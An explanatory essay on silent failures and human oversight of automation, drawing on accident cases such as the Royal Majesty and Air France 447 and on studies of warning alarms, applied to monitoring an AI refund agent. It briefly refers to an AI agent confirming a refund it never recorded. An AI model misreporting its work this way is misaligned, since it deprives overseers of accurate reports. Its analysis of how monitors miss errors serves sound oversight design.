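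Large AI training runs are exposed to silent corruption because they use so many machines. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) reports that it affects about 1 in 1,000 of Meta's machines. If the affected machines are scattered at random, a job on 2,000 machines has an 86% chance of including at least one. The same paper says large training runs can expect one silent corruption every one to two weeks. This estimate is second-hand, and the true rate will depend on the number and type of chips.

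Visible failures are much more common. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 graphics processors, the run stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. Training systems regularly save the model's state as a checkpoint and restart from the last one after a failure. But if nobody has noticed a corruption, the next checkpoint includes the corrupted values too. A single wrong number among a model's billions may have no lasting effect, or it may spoil the training that follows. Engineers have to detect the corruption before they know to go back to a clean checkpoint.

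Data centres look for bad processor cores by running a calculation and comparing the result with a known answer, as Dixit and colleagues explain. They recommend random inputs, because a test that tried only 1.1⁵² would have passed the faulty core 59. Meta (2022) tests machines both in production and when they are already out of service for a reboot, upgrade or repair. Other researchers are trying to check the calculations of ordinary programs as they run, as in the instruction-checking method of *ITHICA* (2026).

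Storage systems combine constant checks with periodic ones. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* cites a 41-month study of 1.53 million disk drives, which found more than 400,000 cases where stored data no longer matched its checksum, a short number computed from the data to reveal changes. The disk controllers missed 30,000 of these, which the systems found only by scrubbing, or periodically rereading all their stored data.

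### Gray failure

The faulty machine at Facebook looked healthy to its monitoring while the application using it was losing files. This fits what Huang and colleagues, in their study of Microsoft's cloud, call a gray failure. (The name has nothing to do with Jim Gray.)

Gray failures happen because a health check usually tests something simpler than the service itself. An "I am alive" message proves only that its sender is running. Suppose one of a company's refund servers loses its connection to the database but still answers health checks. The program that distributes requests keeps sending customers to that server. If the program favours the least busy server, it may even send more than before, because a server that fails every request immediately stays less busy than the others. A spare server may be ready, but it takes over only when the first one is marked as broken.

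A better health check does what a customer would do, for example by issuing a test refund and reading the record back from the database. The monitoring system can also count the failures that other programs report when they use the server. Both methods still miss some failures, because a test refund covers only one account and one amount, and other programs can report only the failures they detect. If the refund server confirmed refunds without recording them, the programs calling it would report no failure until a customer complained.

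### What stopping costs

Without a backup, stopping can cause a long outage. Gray estimated that a well-managed transaction system of his time failed about every two weeks, and that a simple fault could become a 90-minute outage while operators restarted the computer, the database and the network. The resulting availability is 99.6%, which he points out is inadequate for hospital patients and steel mills.

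Stops can also spread. If ten servers each run at 92% of capacity and one halts, the other nine need to run at 102%. If the overload stops another server, the rest have to take on even more. A bad input can also stop one server after another without any overload. The first server rejects the request and halts, then the backup picks up the same request and halts too. Spare capacity helps with overload. To limit the damage from bad inputs, the system can set a request aside for a person after it has stopped two servers, instead of giving it to a third.

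If one unreadable bill stops the company's monthly accounts, an attacker can hold them up by sending one. The script could instead hold back only that bill, put it on a list, add up the others and mark the total as incomplete. This gives an attacker much less power, but only if someone checks the list. An attacker who sends thousands of bad bills can still waste a lot of staff time.

### Failing open and failing closed

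A check can itself break. A system that fails closed blocks the action until the check works again, while one that fails open lets the action go ahead unchecked.

Knight and Leveson describe a railway system around Gothenburg, Sweden, in which two separately written programs control the signals. If their results differ, the signals turn red, which delays trains but prevents collisions. An aircraft can't stop in the air. On the Airbus A310, two programs control the slats and flaps, the movable surfaces on the wings. If their outputs differ by more than a set amount, the system disconnects after a short delay, and the crew use backup procedures to fly and land.

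Whether a system should fail open or fail closed depends on which mistake is worse. A fire door should unlock when the power fails, but a bank vault should stay locked. If the fraud check on an airline's refunds goes down for an hour, failing closed means holding every refund, which delays all the honest customers. Failing open means paying refunds unchecked, and a few may go to thieves. The airline could pay refunds below $50 and hold the rest.

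Failing open is particularly likely to cause silent failures, because an unchecked refund looks the same as a checked one. The component in Wu's system that switched to an unfiltered mode failed open. That may have been a reasonable way to keep the service running, but it needed a warning that somebody would read.

A backup or a majority vote can reasonably hide a fault from users, but operators need to know about it because the system has less protection left. Suppose each of three voting copies normally gives the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question 1,000 times in a million runs. If one breaks and is always wrong, the majority is wrong whenever either of the other two makes a mistake. This happens about 2,000 times in a million runs, twice as often as with a single working copy.

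Gray's example of paired disks shows how much reliability depends on reporting failures. Both disks hold the same data, and each fails on average once in 10,000 hours. If someone replaces a failed disk within 24 hours, the data is lost only if the other disk fails in the meantime. The average time until that happens is about 2.1 million hours, or 240 years, by the usual formula, 10,000² ÷ (2 × 24). Gray's own figure is over 1,000 years, which is more than these inputs support. If the system hides the first failure from operators as well as users, nobody replaces the disk, and the average time until both have failed is only 15,000 hours, or about 20 months.

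## Automation that hides trouble from its operators

Gray's paired disks lose their protection when one fails and nobody notices. Similarly, an autopilot can use up an aircraft's safety margin without the crew knowing.

In February 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747 was over the Pacific when its outer right engine slowly lost power. The uneven thrust would have turned the aircraft to the right, but the autopilot corrected for it until it reached its limit and could no longer hold the aircraft steady. By then the crew had too little time to find the cause and act. The 747 rolled and dived 31,500 feet before they regained control, and it was severely damaged.

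The cognitive scientist Donald Norman (1989), in *The "Problem" of Automation*, attributes accidents like this to missing feedback rather than to automation itself, which often gets the blame. In his view, the autopilot worked properly under normal conditions but gave the crew almost no sign of how much it was compensating. Holding the right course isn't a silent failure, but the crew lost time they could have used to deal with the engine while the aircraft was still flying normally.

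### A leak, a gauge and a talking first officer

In Norman's next case, a crew member noticed the problem in time. An airliner had just levelled off at 35,000 feet. The second officer was feeding all three engines from tank 2, but the gauge for tank 3 was falling. He mentioned this to the captain without knowing what it meant.

The captain sent the second officer into the cabin to look at the wing, and meanwhile noticed that the control wheel was turned to the right. When the first officer switched off the autopilot, the aircraft started to roll. The second officer came back and reported that a large amount of fuel was streaming from the wing. The aircraft was about 2,000 pounds out of balance, and the autopilot had been correcting for the imbalance.

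Norman turns the two cases into a thought experiment in which a captain hands control either to the autopilot or to the first officer, who flies by hand. Both would correct for a leak or a weak engine. But the first officer would probably say something like "I seem to be correcting this thing more and more", and the crew would start looking for the cause much earlier.

The comparison isolates feedback, but its result depends on how much first officers really say. Norman's third case gives some reason for doubt. In 1979, a commuter aircraft came in too low on its approach to an airport on Cape Cod. The first officer commented on the height, but the captain was incapacitated, possibly by a heart attack, and didn't reply. The first officer didn't take over. The captain hardly ever replied anyway, and he was also president of the airline and had just hired the first officer. The crash killed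 the captain and seriously injured the first officer and six passengers.

United Airlines had tested a similar situation in a simulator by having captains pretend to be subtly incapacitated during an approach. A quarter of the aircraft hit the simulated ground. The other crew member needed between 30 seconds and four minutes to recognise and correct the problem.

Norman uses the Cape Cod crash to show that feedback can be missing even without automation. The crash also shows that a human pilot can be as uninformative as an autopilot. The first officer could infer little from the captain's silence because the captain was usually silent.

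### Information that nobody noticed

Norman concedes that, technically, none of these crews lacked information. An autopilot moves the pilots' own controls, so anyone in the fuel-leak cockpit could have seen the wheel slowly turning, but nobody did until the second officer had spoken. Norman later took part in an informal re-enactment in a Boeing 727 simulator at NASA, and the second officer again missed the wheel's position, even though he had read the original incident report.

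If the information is already in view, another dial may not help, and something has to draw the crew's attention to it. An alarm could sound when the autopilot is correcting more than usual. Suppose the autopilot can correct up to 20 units of imbalance and a leak adds one unit a minute. An alarm at the limit gives the crew no time, while an alarm at 10 units gives them 10 minutes and an alarm at 5 units gives them 15. But if gusts often require 5 units of correction, the 5-unit alarm will also sound on many flights where nothing is wrong.

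Norman thought any competent programmer could write such an alarm for a fault that someone had already anticipated. Catching the next fault is harder, because it will involve a different system. To recognise the leak from the fuel gauges, for instance, a program would need to include the fact that tank 3 shouldn't be emptying while only tank 2 feeds the engines. Norman wanted automation to comment steadily on what was happening, as a good crew does in conversation, but he admitted that nobody yet knew how to build it.

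He also suggests that designers leave feedback out because the automation works without it. A designer whose job is to make the equipment control the aircraft is finished once it does so. The crew needs feedback only because the equipment sometimes fails.

### What automation leaves people to do

Norman was building on *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a short paper mainly about industrial plants. In it, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge calls something an irony when its result is the direct opposite of what one might expect. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) describes such an irony as a solution that makes a problem bigger.

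Designers may automate a plant because they consider its operators unreliable. But they leave the operators with whatever they couldn't automate, which usually includes noticing when the automation fails and then taking over.

Bainbridge cites studies showing that even highly motivated people can't watch a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. An alarm can take over the monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. Making operators write down readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without taking in what they mean.

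Taking over is also difficult because manual skills fade when people don't use them. Operators also need time to form a picture of what the plant is doing. Those who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but someone who takes over in an emergency can't do that. Better automation makes both problems worse, since it gives operators less practice. Bainbridge therefore suggests that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training.

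Two years before the China Airlines accident, Bainbridge warned that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by correcting for it until it is beyond control. She recommended that the automation also monitor for unusual changes. When something goes wrong, people often carry on with reduced performance. Engineers tend to count this as a strength, but Bainbridge didn't want computers to imitate it and wrote that "automatic systems should fail obviously".

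### The complacency experiment

Bainbridge drew on other people's studies, not an experiment of her own. Ten years later, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) measured how well people catch errors made by automation they are supposed to be watching. Volunteers at a simulated cockpit display tracked a target and managed fuel by hand, while an automated system dealt with abnormal engine readings. The automation missed some of these readings, and the volunteers had to catch those.

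For some volunteers, the automation's reliability stayed at either 87.5% or about 56% throughout. For others, it switched between those two levels every ten minutes. The volunteers with constant reliability caught only about a third of the readings the automation missed, while those with varying reliability caught about four-fifths. The varying automation's average reliability was midway between the two constant levels, so the difference probably arose because the changes kept people checking.

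When watching the gauges was the volunteers' only task, they detected failures very efficiently, and the automation's reliability made no difference. So they were able to monitor the system, but when they had other tasks, many attended to those instead. This is often sensible, because a person with three tasks, one of which mostly needs little attention, will get more done by concentrating on the other two. Parasuraman and Riley later listed workload among the factors that affect how well people monitor automation, along with its reliability and consistency.

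The good results in the single-task version don't contradict Bainbridge's half-hour limit, which applies to displays on which almost nothing happens, because the volunteers had failures to find in every session. The experiment also provides little evidence about how people monitor equipment that fails once in several years, since even its better automation missed one abnormal reading in eight. People would probably watch such equipment even less closely, but that conclusion comes from the older studies of attention.

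Making automation erratic to keep people watching it would be a poor idea. Bainbridge advised against artificially raising a computer's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting it.

### The Royal Majesty

The cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston at about noon on 9 June 1995, with 1,509 people on board. According to *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the cable to the ship's GPS antenna came loose 52 minutes after departure, and the receiver lost its satellite signal. The signal returned briefly, then disappeared for the rest of the voyage.

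The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its last known position, speed and compass heading. The estimate does not account for sideways drift, and an east-northeasterly wind was pushing the ship off course. The autopilot steered by the estimates as if they were satellite positions, and the map on the radar screen showed the ship on its planned track while it was drifting away by about half a nautical mile every hour.

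The ship had at least six possible warnings of the problem:

| Possible warning | Why it didn't alert the officers |
|---|---|
| Chirps from the GPS receiver | They lasted one second in total, and the receiver was in the chart room behind the main console |
| The letters "DR" and "SOL" on the receiver's screen | They were very small, and no officer noticed them |
| A loud external alarm | The installer had never connected one |
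| A marker in the receiver's data showing that the position was invalid | The autopilot's manufacturer had not programmed it to check the marker |
| The autopilot's position alarm | It compared two estimates that shared the same error |
| The depth alarm | Somebody had left it at the harbour setting of 0 metres, where it could not sound |

The position alarm, which should have been the best protection, could not detect the drift. The autopilot continuously estimated the ship's position by dead reckoning, and a loud alarm went off if that estimate differed from the GPS receiver's position by more than 200 metres. But once the receiver was also using dead reckoning, both estimates relied on the same speed and compass readings, so they agreed however far the ship drifted. Comparing two copies of one program can't reveal a bug they share for the same reason.

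The alarm had usually sounded during earlier, brief losses of GPS accuracy. The officers probably took its silence on this voyage as evidence that the GPS was working.

The ship's master also required an hourly position on the paper chart, but the officers copied the coordinates from the GPS receiver, so the chart wasn't the separate check it appeared to be. They knew what "DR" and "SOL" meant, but all of them testified that they hadn't seen the letters on the screen they were reading from. This is much what one would expect from Bainbridge's remark about copying numbers.

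The crew could have checked the GPS throughout against the ship's Loran-C receiver, which finds a position independently, from radio stations on land. The NTSB found no evidence that the receiver was faulty. The chief officer testified that he compared the GPS and Loran-C positions at five and six o'clock on the second afternoon and found them about a mile apart. His account is hard to believe, because at a steady drift the ship would have been about 14 miles off course by then. The NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking the two.

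A small change to the autopilot could have alerted the crew to the drift. Near Bermuda, the two receivers' positions normally differed by up to a mile. If the autopilot had compared the positions and sounded an alarm when they differed by two miles, the alarm would have gone off roughly four hours after the drift began, more than a day before the ship ran aground.

As the ship approached the American coast, the officers got other signs that something was wrong. At about 6:45 p.m., the chief officer saw a radar target where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. Glare from the setting sun kept him from identifying it by eye, and the target was probably another buoy, far to the west. The second officer took over at eight. At about 8:30 a lookout reported a yellow light, and shortly afterwards both lookouts reported several high red lights. The second officer acknowledged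 the reports and did nothing. He never saw the next buoy either, but when the master asked about it at about 9:45, he said he had, because the GPS showed the ship on its track. He had confirmed something that hadn't happened, as the airline agent did in its refund message.

Soon after 10:10, a lookout reported blue and white water straight ahead, and again the second officer acknowledged the report and did nothing. At 10:25 the ship ran onto a shoal near Nantucket Island, 17 miles from where the officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The NTSB says the crew failed to notice the problem for more than 34 hours, but that is the length of the whole voyage, and the signal was first lost about 33 and a half hours before the grounding.

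Professional Mariner, a trade magazine, complained that the NTSB had concentrated on automation and almost ignored basic navigation. The complaint is a little unfair, because the NTSB criticises the officers' watchkeeping at length, but it is reasonable about the last few hours. By then the lookouts were warning someone who could act, so the failure was no longer silent. For the previous 30 hours, however, the ship was in open ocean with no buoys or lights to check the map against, and only a comparison of instruments would have revealed the error.

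The NTSB calls the loose cable and the autopilot's failure to recognise bad data a "silent" failure mode. Its *Safety Recommendation* (1997), a letter to the International Chamber of Shipping, recommends critical alarms that keep sounding until somebody turns them off, and systems that compare independent position receivers and alert the crew when their positions differ. A continuous alarm would have helped on the first afternoon, because the officers knew what a GPS failure was and had a working alternative.

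### Air France 447

Missing feedback is only part of the problem, because a crew may be unable to cope even when its automation fails obviously. The autopilot of an Air France Airbus A330 failed in this way on 1 June 2009, during a flight from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, and all 228 people on board died.

The French air accident investigation bureau, the BEA, found in its 2012 final report that ice crystals had blocked the airspeed probes while the aircraft was cruising at 35,000 feet. The speed readings no longer agreed, so the autopilot disconnected with a warning, followed soon afterwards by the automatic thrust control. One of the two pilots in the cockpit immediately said he had the controls. The captain was on his rest break.

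The aircraft was still flying normally, and holding its nose angle and thrust roughly steady would have kept it flying. Instead, the pilot pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings met the air at too steep an angle to hold it up. It fell into the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, though the speed readings were wrong for only about the first minute of that time.

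A stall warning sounded almost continuously for nearly a minute as the aircraft stalled, but neither pilot mentioned it. It then stopped while the aircraft was still stalled, because the system was designed to ignore readings taken at very low measured airspeeds. The warning stayed silent while the crew were making the wrong inputs. When the pilot later lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the measured speed rose enough to start it again.

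The pilots also learned very little about the cause from the disconnection. The computers had detected that the airspeeds disagreed, but no cockpit message clearly showed this, and the BEA listed that among the factors contributing to the accident. The pilots had to work out the problem from a series of other messages while flying by hand at high altitude, which they had little training in. Bainbridge had described this situation, in which people with little recent practice have to take over when the task is unusually hard.

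An autopilot that kept flying on false airspeeds could have caused the same stall with even less warning, so the accident doesn't show that a silent failure would have been better. Other crews had also lost their airspeed readings in cruise and kept control. The visible failure gave the Air France crew a chance that the China Airlines crew never had, but to use it, the Air France pilots needed to know what had failed and what to do about it.

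A useful signal has to come early and be easy to interpret. The China Airlines crew could interpret the aircraft's roll well enough, but too late to prevent the dive. The Air France crew knew at once that the autopilot had disconnected, but not why. A message that the airspeed readings disagreed, with an instruction to hold the nose angle and thrust, would have come just as early and been far more useful, although a startled crew might still have missed it.

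The longer people need to understand a signal, the earlier it has to come. Norman later applied the argument to cars in a talk, *The Human Side of Automation* (2014). Pilots at cruising altitude may have several minutes to work out what is wrong, but a driver may have only one or two seconds. In that time, a car at 60 miles an hour travels roughly 90 to 180 feet. Norman wants the car to tell the driver when its automation is nearing its limits, but he warns that too many signals are worse than too few. He would also leave decisions such as the route and speed to the driver, so that the driver is already paying attention if the car suddenly needs help.

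## How warnings change the chance that an error goes unnoticed

Norman's worry about too many signals applies to any warning system, and some simple arithmetic shows why.

Suppose the airline's refund agent takes 1,000 actions in a week and gets 20 of them wrong. A second program examines each action before it takes effect and flags the suspicious ones for a human overseer. It flags 80% of the wrong actions and, by mistake, 10% of the correct ones:

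| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Wrong** | 16 hits | 4 missed errors | 20 |
| **Correct** | 98 false alarms | 882 | 980 |
| **Total** | 114 | 886 | 1,000 |

Of the 1,000 actions, 114 are flagged, and only 16 of those, or 14%, are wrong. The share is low even though the warning catches 80% of errors, because there are 49 times as many correct actions as wrong ones and the warning also flags a tenth of the correct ones. Without the flags, the overseer knows only that 2% of all actions are wrong. A flagged action is seven times as likely to be wrong as the average action, while only 4 of the 886 unflagged actions, or 0.45%, are wrong.

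If p is the share of actions that are wrong, h the share of wrong actions that the program flags, and f the share of correct actions that it flags, then:

share of flagged actions that are wrong = ph / (ph + (1 − p)f)

Here that is 0.016 / (0.016 + 0.098) = 0.14. The result depends heavily on p. If the agent got 200 actions in 1,000 wrong, about two in three of the same program's flags would be correct. If it got only 2 wrong, fewer than two in a hundred would be correct. As an agent improves, its overseer sees about as many flags as before, but fewer of them identify actual errors.

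### Setting the threshold

Someone has to set the warning threshold, which is how suspicious an action must look before the program flags it. Lowering the threshold catches more errors but also causes more false alarms, because some correct actions look more suspicious than some wrong ones.

Signal detection theory, the standard mathematical treatment of this problem, often assumes that the suspicion scores of correct and wrong actions form two overlapping bell curves of equal width. On that assumption, moving the threshold in the refund example gives these results:

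| Threshold | Hits | Missed errors | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 10 | 10 | 17 | 37% |
| Medium (as above) | 16 | 4 | 98 | 14% |
| Low | 19 | 1 | 310 | 6% |

Lowering the threshold from high to medium adds 87 flags for the overseer to check and leads to 6 more errors being found, which is between 14 and 15 extra checks per error. Lowering it again, from medium to low, adds 215 flags but only 3 more errors, or about 72 checks per error. If a check takes two minutes, finding each of those last three errors takes well over two hours. That much work is clearly justified to catch a $5,000 payment to the wrong account, but not a misspelt name.

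Moving the threshold doesn't improve the program's ability to tell wrong actions from correct ones. One measure of this ability is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong action gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen correct one. That chance is 50% for guessing, 100% for a perfect program, and about 93% for the program in the example.

This example assumes better error detection than language models can achieve. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews how well the models' own confidence separates right from wrong answers to factual questions, and finds that most scores are between 70% and 85%. With a score of 80%, a program that caught the same 16 errors would raise about 356 false alarms instead of 98, and only about 4% of its warnings would point to real errors.

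### Three overseers with the same warning

The number of errors that go through also depends on the overseer. Ana checks all 114 flagged actions and stops the 16 wrong ones, so only the 4 errors the program did not flag go through.

Ben gets the same flags but ignores half of them because he has grown tired of false alarms. He stops 8 errors, and 12 go through.

Chloe used to check all 1,000 actions. She caught 90% of the errors and missed 2 a week. Since the airline introduced the warning, she has checked only the flagged actions, and now 4 errors a week go unnoticed.

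The warning has doubled the number of errors that Chloe lets through, because it catches 80% of them and she used to catch 90%. But it has also cut her checks from 1,000 to 114, which the airline may well think is worth the extra missed errors. If she had only ever had time for 114 checks and had chosen the actions at random, she would have found two or three errors a week and let about 18 through, so she would have done much better with the warning. Most overseers of busy agents are just as short of time, so they would probably benefit from a warning like this.

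In *Why are people’s decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) describe operators' "apparent over-reliance on automation" as a recognised source of bad outcomes. Chloe's over-reliance may be only apparent, because she may have judged correctly that her time was more useful elsewhere, even though more errors now get past her.

These figures assume that anyone who checks a flagged error recognises it. Chloe overlooked one error in ten when she checked everything. If she still overlooks one in ten of the flagged errors, she stops 14.4 on average and 5.6 go through. She might overlook fewer, because flags might make her look harder and she now has more time for each check.

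Ben's figure assumes that he ignores flags at random. If he can tell at a glance that some are false, ignoring those does less harm. The example also assumes that checking a correct action does no harm, although a nervous overseer might block some refunds that customers were owed.

Chloe could also have used the flags and kept checking everything. She would then let through only a tenth of the 4 unflagged errors, or 0.4 a week, but she would save no time. The 0.4 figure assumes that the errors the program misses are no harder for her to spot than the rest. They may well be harder, because an error that is close enough to normal for the program to miss can look normal to a person too.

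### Compliance and reliance

Ben lets errors through because he ignores flags, while Chloe lets them through because she trusts the absence of a flag. Joachim Meyer's *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001) suggested that trust in a warning system has two separate dimensions, compliance and reliance. He developed the idea in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004). A later paper by Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, defines compliance as the tendency to do what an alert calls for, and reliance as the tendency to do nothing when there is no alert.

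Ben's compliance is low and Chloe's reliance is high. Like Chloe, the officers of the Royal Majesty probably relied heavily on their silent position alarm.

A perfectly rational overseer would base compliance on how often flagged actions are wrong (14% in the refund example) and reliance on how often unflagged actions are wrong (0.45%). If a program raised many false alarms but never missed an error, the overseer could be sceptical of its flags and still safely ignore everything it didn't flag.

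People don't follow this rule exactly. In Meyer's 2001 experiment, students used a warning indicator to help them sort items in a task that resembled controlling a production process. They partly adjusted their responses to how valid the warnings were. But when the warnings were not valid, the students kept responding to them throughout the experiment, so they complied more than they should have.

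### False alarms compared with missed failures

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, compared the two kinds of warning error by giving 32 students two tasks to do at once. The students used a joystick to keep a drifting ball on target while watching a gauge, and pressed a key if its reading left a safe range, which changed every 30 seconds. The gauge was deliberately hard to read, so checking it took effort.

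After some practice, each student completed 80 trials, and the gauge left the safe range in half of them. One group had no help. The other three had an automated aid that spoke a word when it detected a failure:

- The perfect aid announced all 40 failures and raised no false alarms.
- The aid prone to false alarms announced all 40 failures but also raised 32 false alarms.
- The aid prone to misses announced only 8 of the 40 failures but raised no false alarms.

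Both imperfect aids were therefore wrong in 32 of the 80 trials. The detection score in these results measures how well the students told failures from normal readings, counting both the failures they overlooked and the ones they wrongly reported:

| Aid | Detection score (higher is better) | Average time to report a failure | Time to report after a true alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.03 | 0.82 s | n/a |
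| Perfect | 3.20 | 0.42 s | 0.41 s |
| Prone to false alarms | 2.04 | 1.91 s | 1.69 s |
| Prone to misses | 2.61 | 0.88 s | 0.37 s |

Students whose aid raised false alarms were slower and less accurate than students with no aid. Students whose aid missed most failures did about as well as those with no aid. Dixon and colleagues conclude that false alarms do more damage than misses.

However, the groups barely differed in how many failures they overlooked, which is the important number for silent failures. Students with the false-alarm-prone aid reported 93% of the 40 failures, so they overlooked about 3. Students with the miss-prone aid reported all 8 of the announced failures and 95% of the 32 unannounced ones, so they overlooked about 2, roughly the same as with the perfect aid. The groups differed more in how often they reported failures that hadn't happened. The false-alarm group agreed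 with 35% of the false alarms and so reported about 12 such failures each, compared with about 7 in the miss-prone group and 3 with the perfect aid.

An aid that missed four failures in five did little harm because the students knew what to expect. The researchers had told them which kind of mistake the aid would make, half the trials contained a failure, and the screen showed them after each trial whether they had been right. Nobody has told Chloe which kind of mistake her warning makes, and errors are rare in her work. She finds out about a false alarm as soon as she checks it, but she may never find out about a missed error, so she has much less reason than the students to stop relying on the warning. The experiment shows that people can make up for a warning's misses if they know about them, but it probably understates the danger when they don't.

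The study also shows that compliance and reliance aren't fully independent. The false-alarm-prone aid was silent only when nothing was wrong, so during those periods the students could safely have ignored the gauge and concentrated on the joystick. Yet they tracked the ball worse than students with the perfect aid, presumably because they kept looking at the gauge. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are so noticeable and annoying that people may come to see the whole system as unreliable, without considering which kind of mistake it makes.

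*Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, an earlier experiment by Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, tracked pilots' eyes as they flew a simulated drone. Dixon and colleagues report that frequent false alarms drew the pilots' attention towards the gauges and away from their other tasks, though the evidence was statistically weak. If false alarms affected Chloe the same way, she might go back to checking some unflagged actions and catch a few more errors, but her other work would suffer.

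### Crying wolf

Researchers call it the cry-wolf effect when false alarms make people respond less to real ones. In some alarm experiments, people responded more slowly when fewer than half of the alarms were real, and in others they ignored alarms completely. Only 14% of the refund flags are right, so Ben's behaviour is plausible.

The evidence from Dixon's students is less dramatic. Of the 72 alarms from the false-alarm-prone aid, 40 (56%) were real. The students reported most of the real failures, but they took about four times as long to respond to a true alarm as students with the perfect aid, probably because they checked the gauge before pressing the key. An overseer ought to check a doubtful flag in the same way. A delay of just over a second makes no difference to a refund, but it is too long for a driver who has only one or two seconds to react.

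Meyer's students, by contrast, kept responding to warnings that weren't valid. False alarms can therefore lead people to ignore warnings, but they don't always. The effect probably depends on how much effort a check takes, what else people have to do, and how long they have lived with the alarm. A laboratory session may be a poor guide to how an employee responds after reading false alarms every working day for a year.

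Ignoring flags can also be reasonable. Suppose each check costs Ben's employer $2 in time. If a wrong refund costs $100, checking a flag saves $14 on average (14% of $100), so he should check every flag. If a wrong refund costs $10, a check saves only $1.40, so he should check none. Checking half of them makes sense only if he runs out of time, because he can't tell which flags are more likely to be right.

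### Alarms that state a likelihood

An alarm can also show how likely it is to be right, which helps Ben choose which flags to check. Suppose the program marks the 27 most suspicious actions in red and the other 87 flagged actions in amber. According to the table of thresholds, the red flags include 10 errors and the amber ones 6, so a red flag is right 37% of the time and an amber flag 7%. Ben still has patience for only 57 checks. If he checks all the red flags and 30 of the amber ones, he stops about 12 of the 20 errors instead of 8.

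In 1988, Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested alarms of this kind, which they called likelihood alarm displays. The participants' main task was tracking, but they also had to decide whether a set of four numbers came from a "signal" or a "no-signal" condition. A simulated monitoring system indicated how likely a signal was. The researchers concluded that likelihood displays can help people divide their attention between tasks and give them information they can use in their decisions, without necessarily demanding more attention.

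Later evidence is less encouraging. In four experiments reported in a dissertation, Colcombe compared two-stage and three-stage alerts on a cockpit display of nearby air traffic. A lower alarm threshold produced more false alarms, and people then did worse at the tracking or memory task they were doing at the same time. Adding a likelihood stage didn't reduce this decline. Sounds were especially disruptive because they immediately drew people's attention to the traffic display.

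The two results are compatible. People learn how seriously to take an alarm only after it has interrupted them, so grading a noisy alarm doesn't make it interrupt them less. Ben's flags, by contrast, wait in a list that he can sort by colour before he starts. Grades are therefore more promising for reviewing an agent's work afterwards, or before a batch of actions takes effect, than for a cockpit. They also depend on the program estimating the likelihoods roughly correctly. If it marked the worst errors amber, Ben would miss more of them than before.

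### Stated doubt in AI answers

A language model can warn its user in ordinary words, such as by writing "I'm not sure" before its answer. A warning before a wrong answer is a hit, a warning before a right answer is a false alarm, and a wrong answer without a warning is a missed error.

People rely on an answer far more when it is worded confidently. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer to a trivia question when it came with different phrases. They did so 4% of the time after "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% after "I'm pretty sure it's" and 88% after "I'm sure it's". These results don't show whether expressing doubt helps people end up with better answers.

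Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) also measured accuracy in *I'm Not Sure, But*. Their 404 participants each answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and could use any source. Most also saw answers attributed to a fictional AI search engine. The researchers had taken these answers from Microsoft's Copilot and chosen them so that exactly half were wrong. In one group, half of the answers began with first-person doubt ("I'm not sure, but it seems..."), and in another, half began with impersonal doubt ("There is uncertainty, but it seems...").

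| Group | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AI without doubt | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with first-person doubt | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| AI with impersonal doubt | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

When the AI expressed doubt in the first person, people agreed with it less and answered more accurately, and both effects were statistically significant. Impersonal doubt had smaller effects that could be due to chance. First-person doubt also made people less keen to use the system in future, so a company that adds it may improve accuracy but lose users.

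Kim and colleagues chose at random which answers the AI would express doubt about, so those answers were no more likely to be wrong than the others. The doubt still helped, because the AI was wrong half the time and people had a better source in their own internet searches. Without the AI, 93% of answers drew on those searches, and people got about three-quarters of the questions right. With the AI and no stated doubt, that share fell to 19%. Anything that sent people back to their own searches was therefore likely to improve their results.

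With a more reliable AI, random doubt could do harm. In the group that saw first-person doubt, people got 52.0% of questions right when the AI was wrong and hedged, and 43.6% when it was wrong and didn't. When the AI was right, hedging cut their accuracy from 92.2% to 89.2%. If those differences held for other systems, random first-person doubt would help only when the AI was wrong more than about 26% of the time. For impersonal doubt, the threshold would be about 43%. These are rough figures from an exploratory analysis.

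First-person doubt may also have made people warier of answers that expressed no doubt, which in Meyer's terms is a fall in reliance. When the AI was wrong and didn't hedge, people in the first-person group still got 43.6% right, compared with 33.0% in the group that never saw any doubt. The impersonal group got 32.8% right, so it showed no sign of the same effect. The first-person group's higher score may be due to chance, but if it is real, occasional doubt can help people catch errors that the AI doesn't flag.

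In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when expressed doubt does carry information. They showed 301 people answers from three models that are now old (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o). Participants estimated how likely each answer was to be right and, for the multiple-choice questions, then gave their own answer.

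The models' internal confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than people did after reading the models' ordinary explanations. If one right and one wrong answer were picked at random, the model would be more confident in the right one 75% to 78% of the time. People would be more confident in the right one only 59% to 60% of the time, little better than guessing. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

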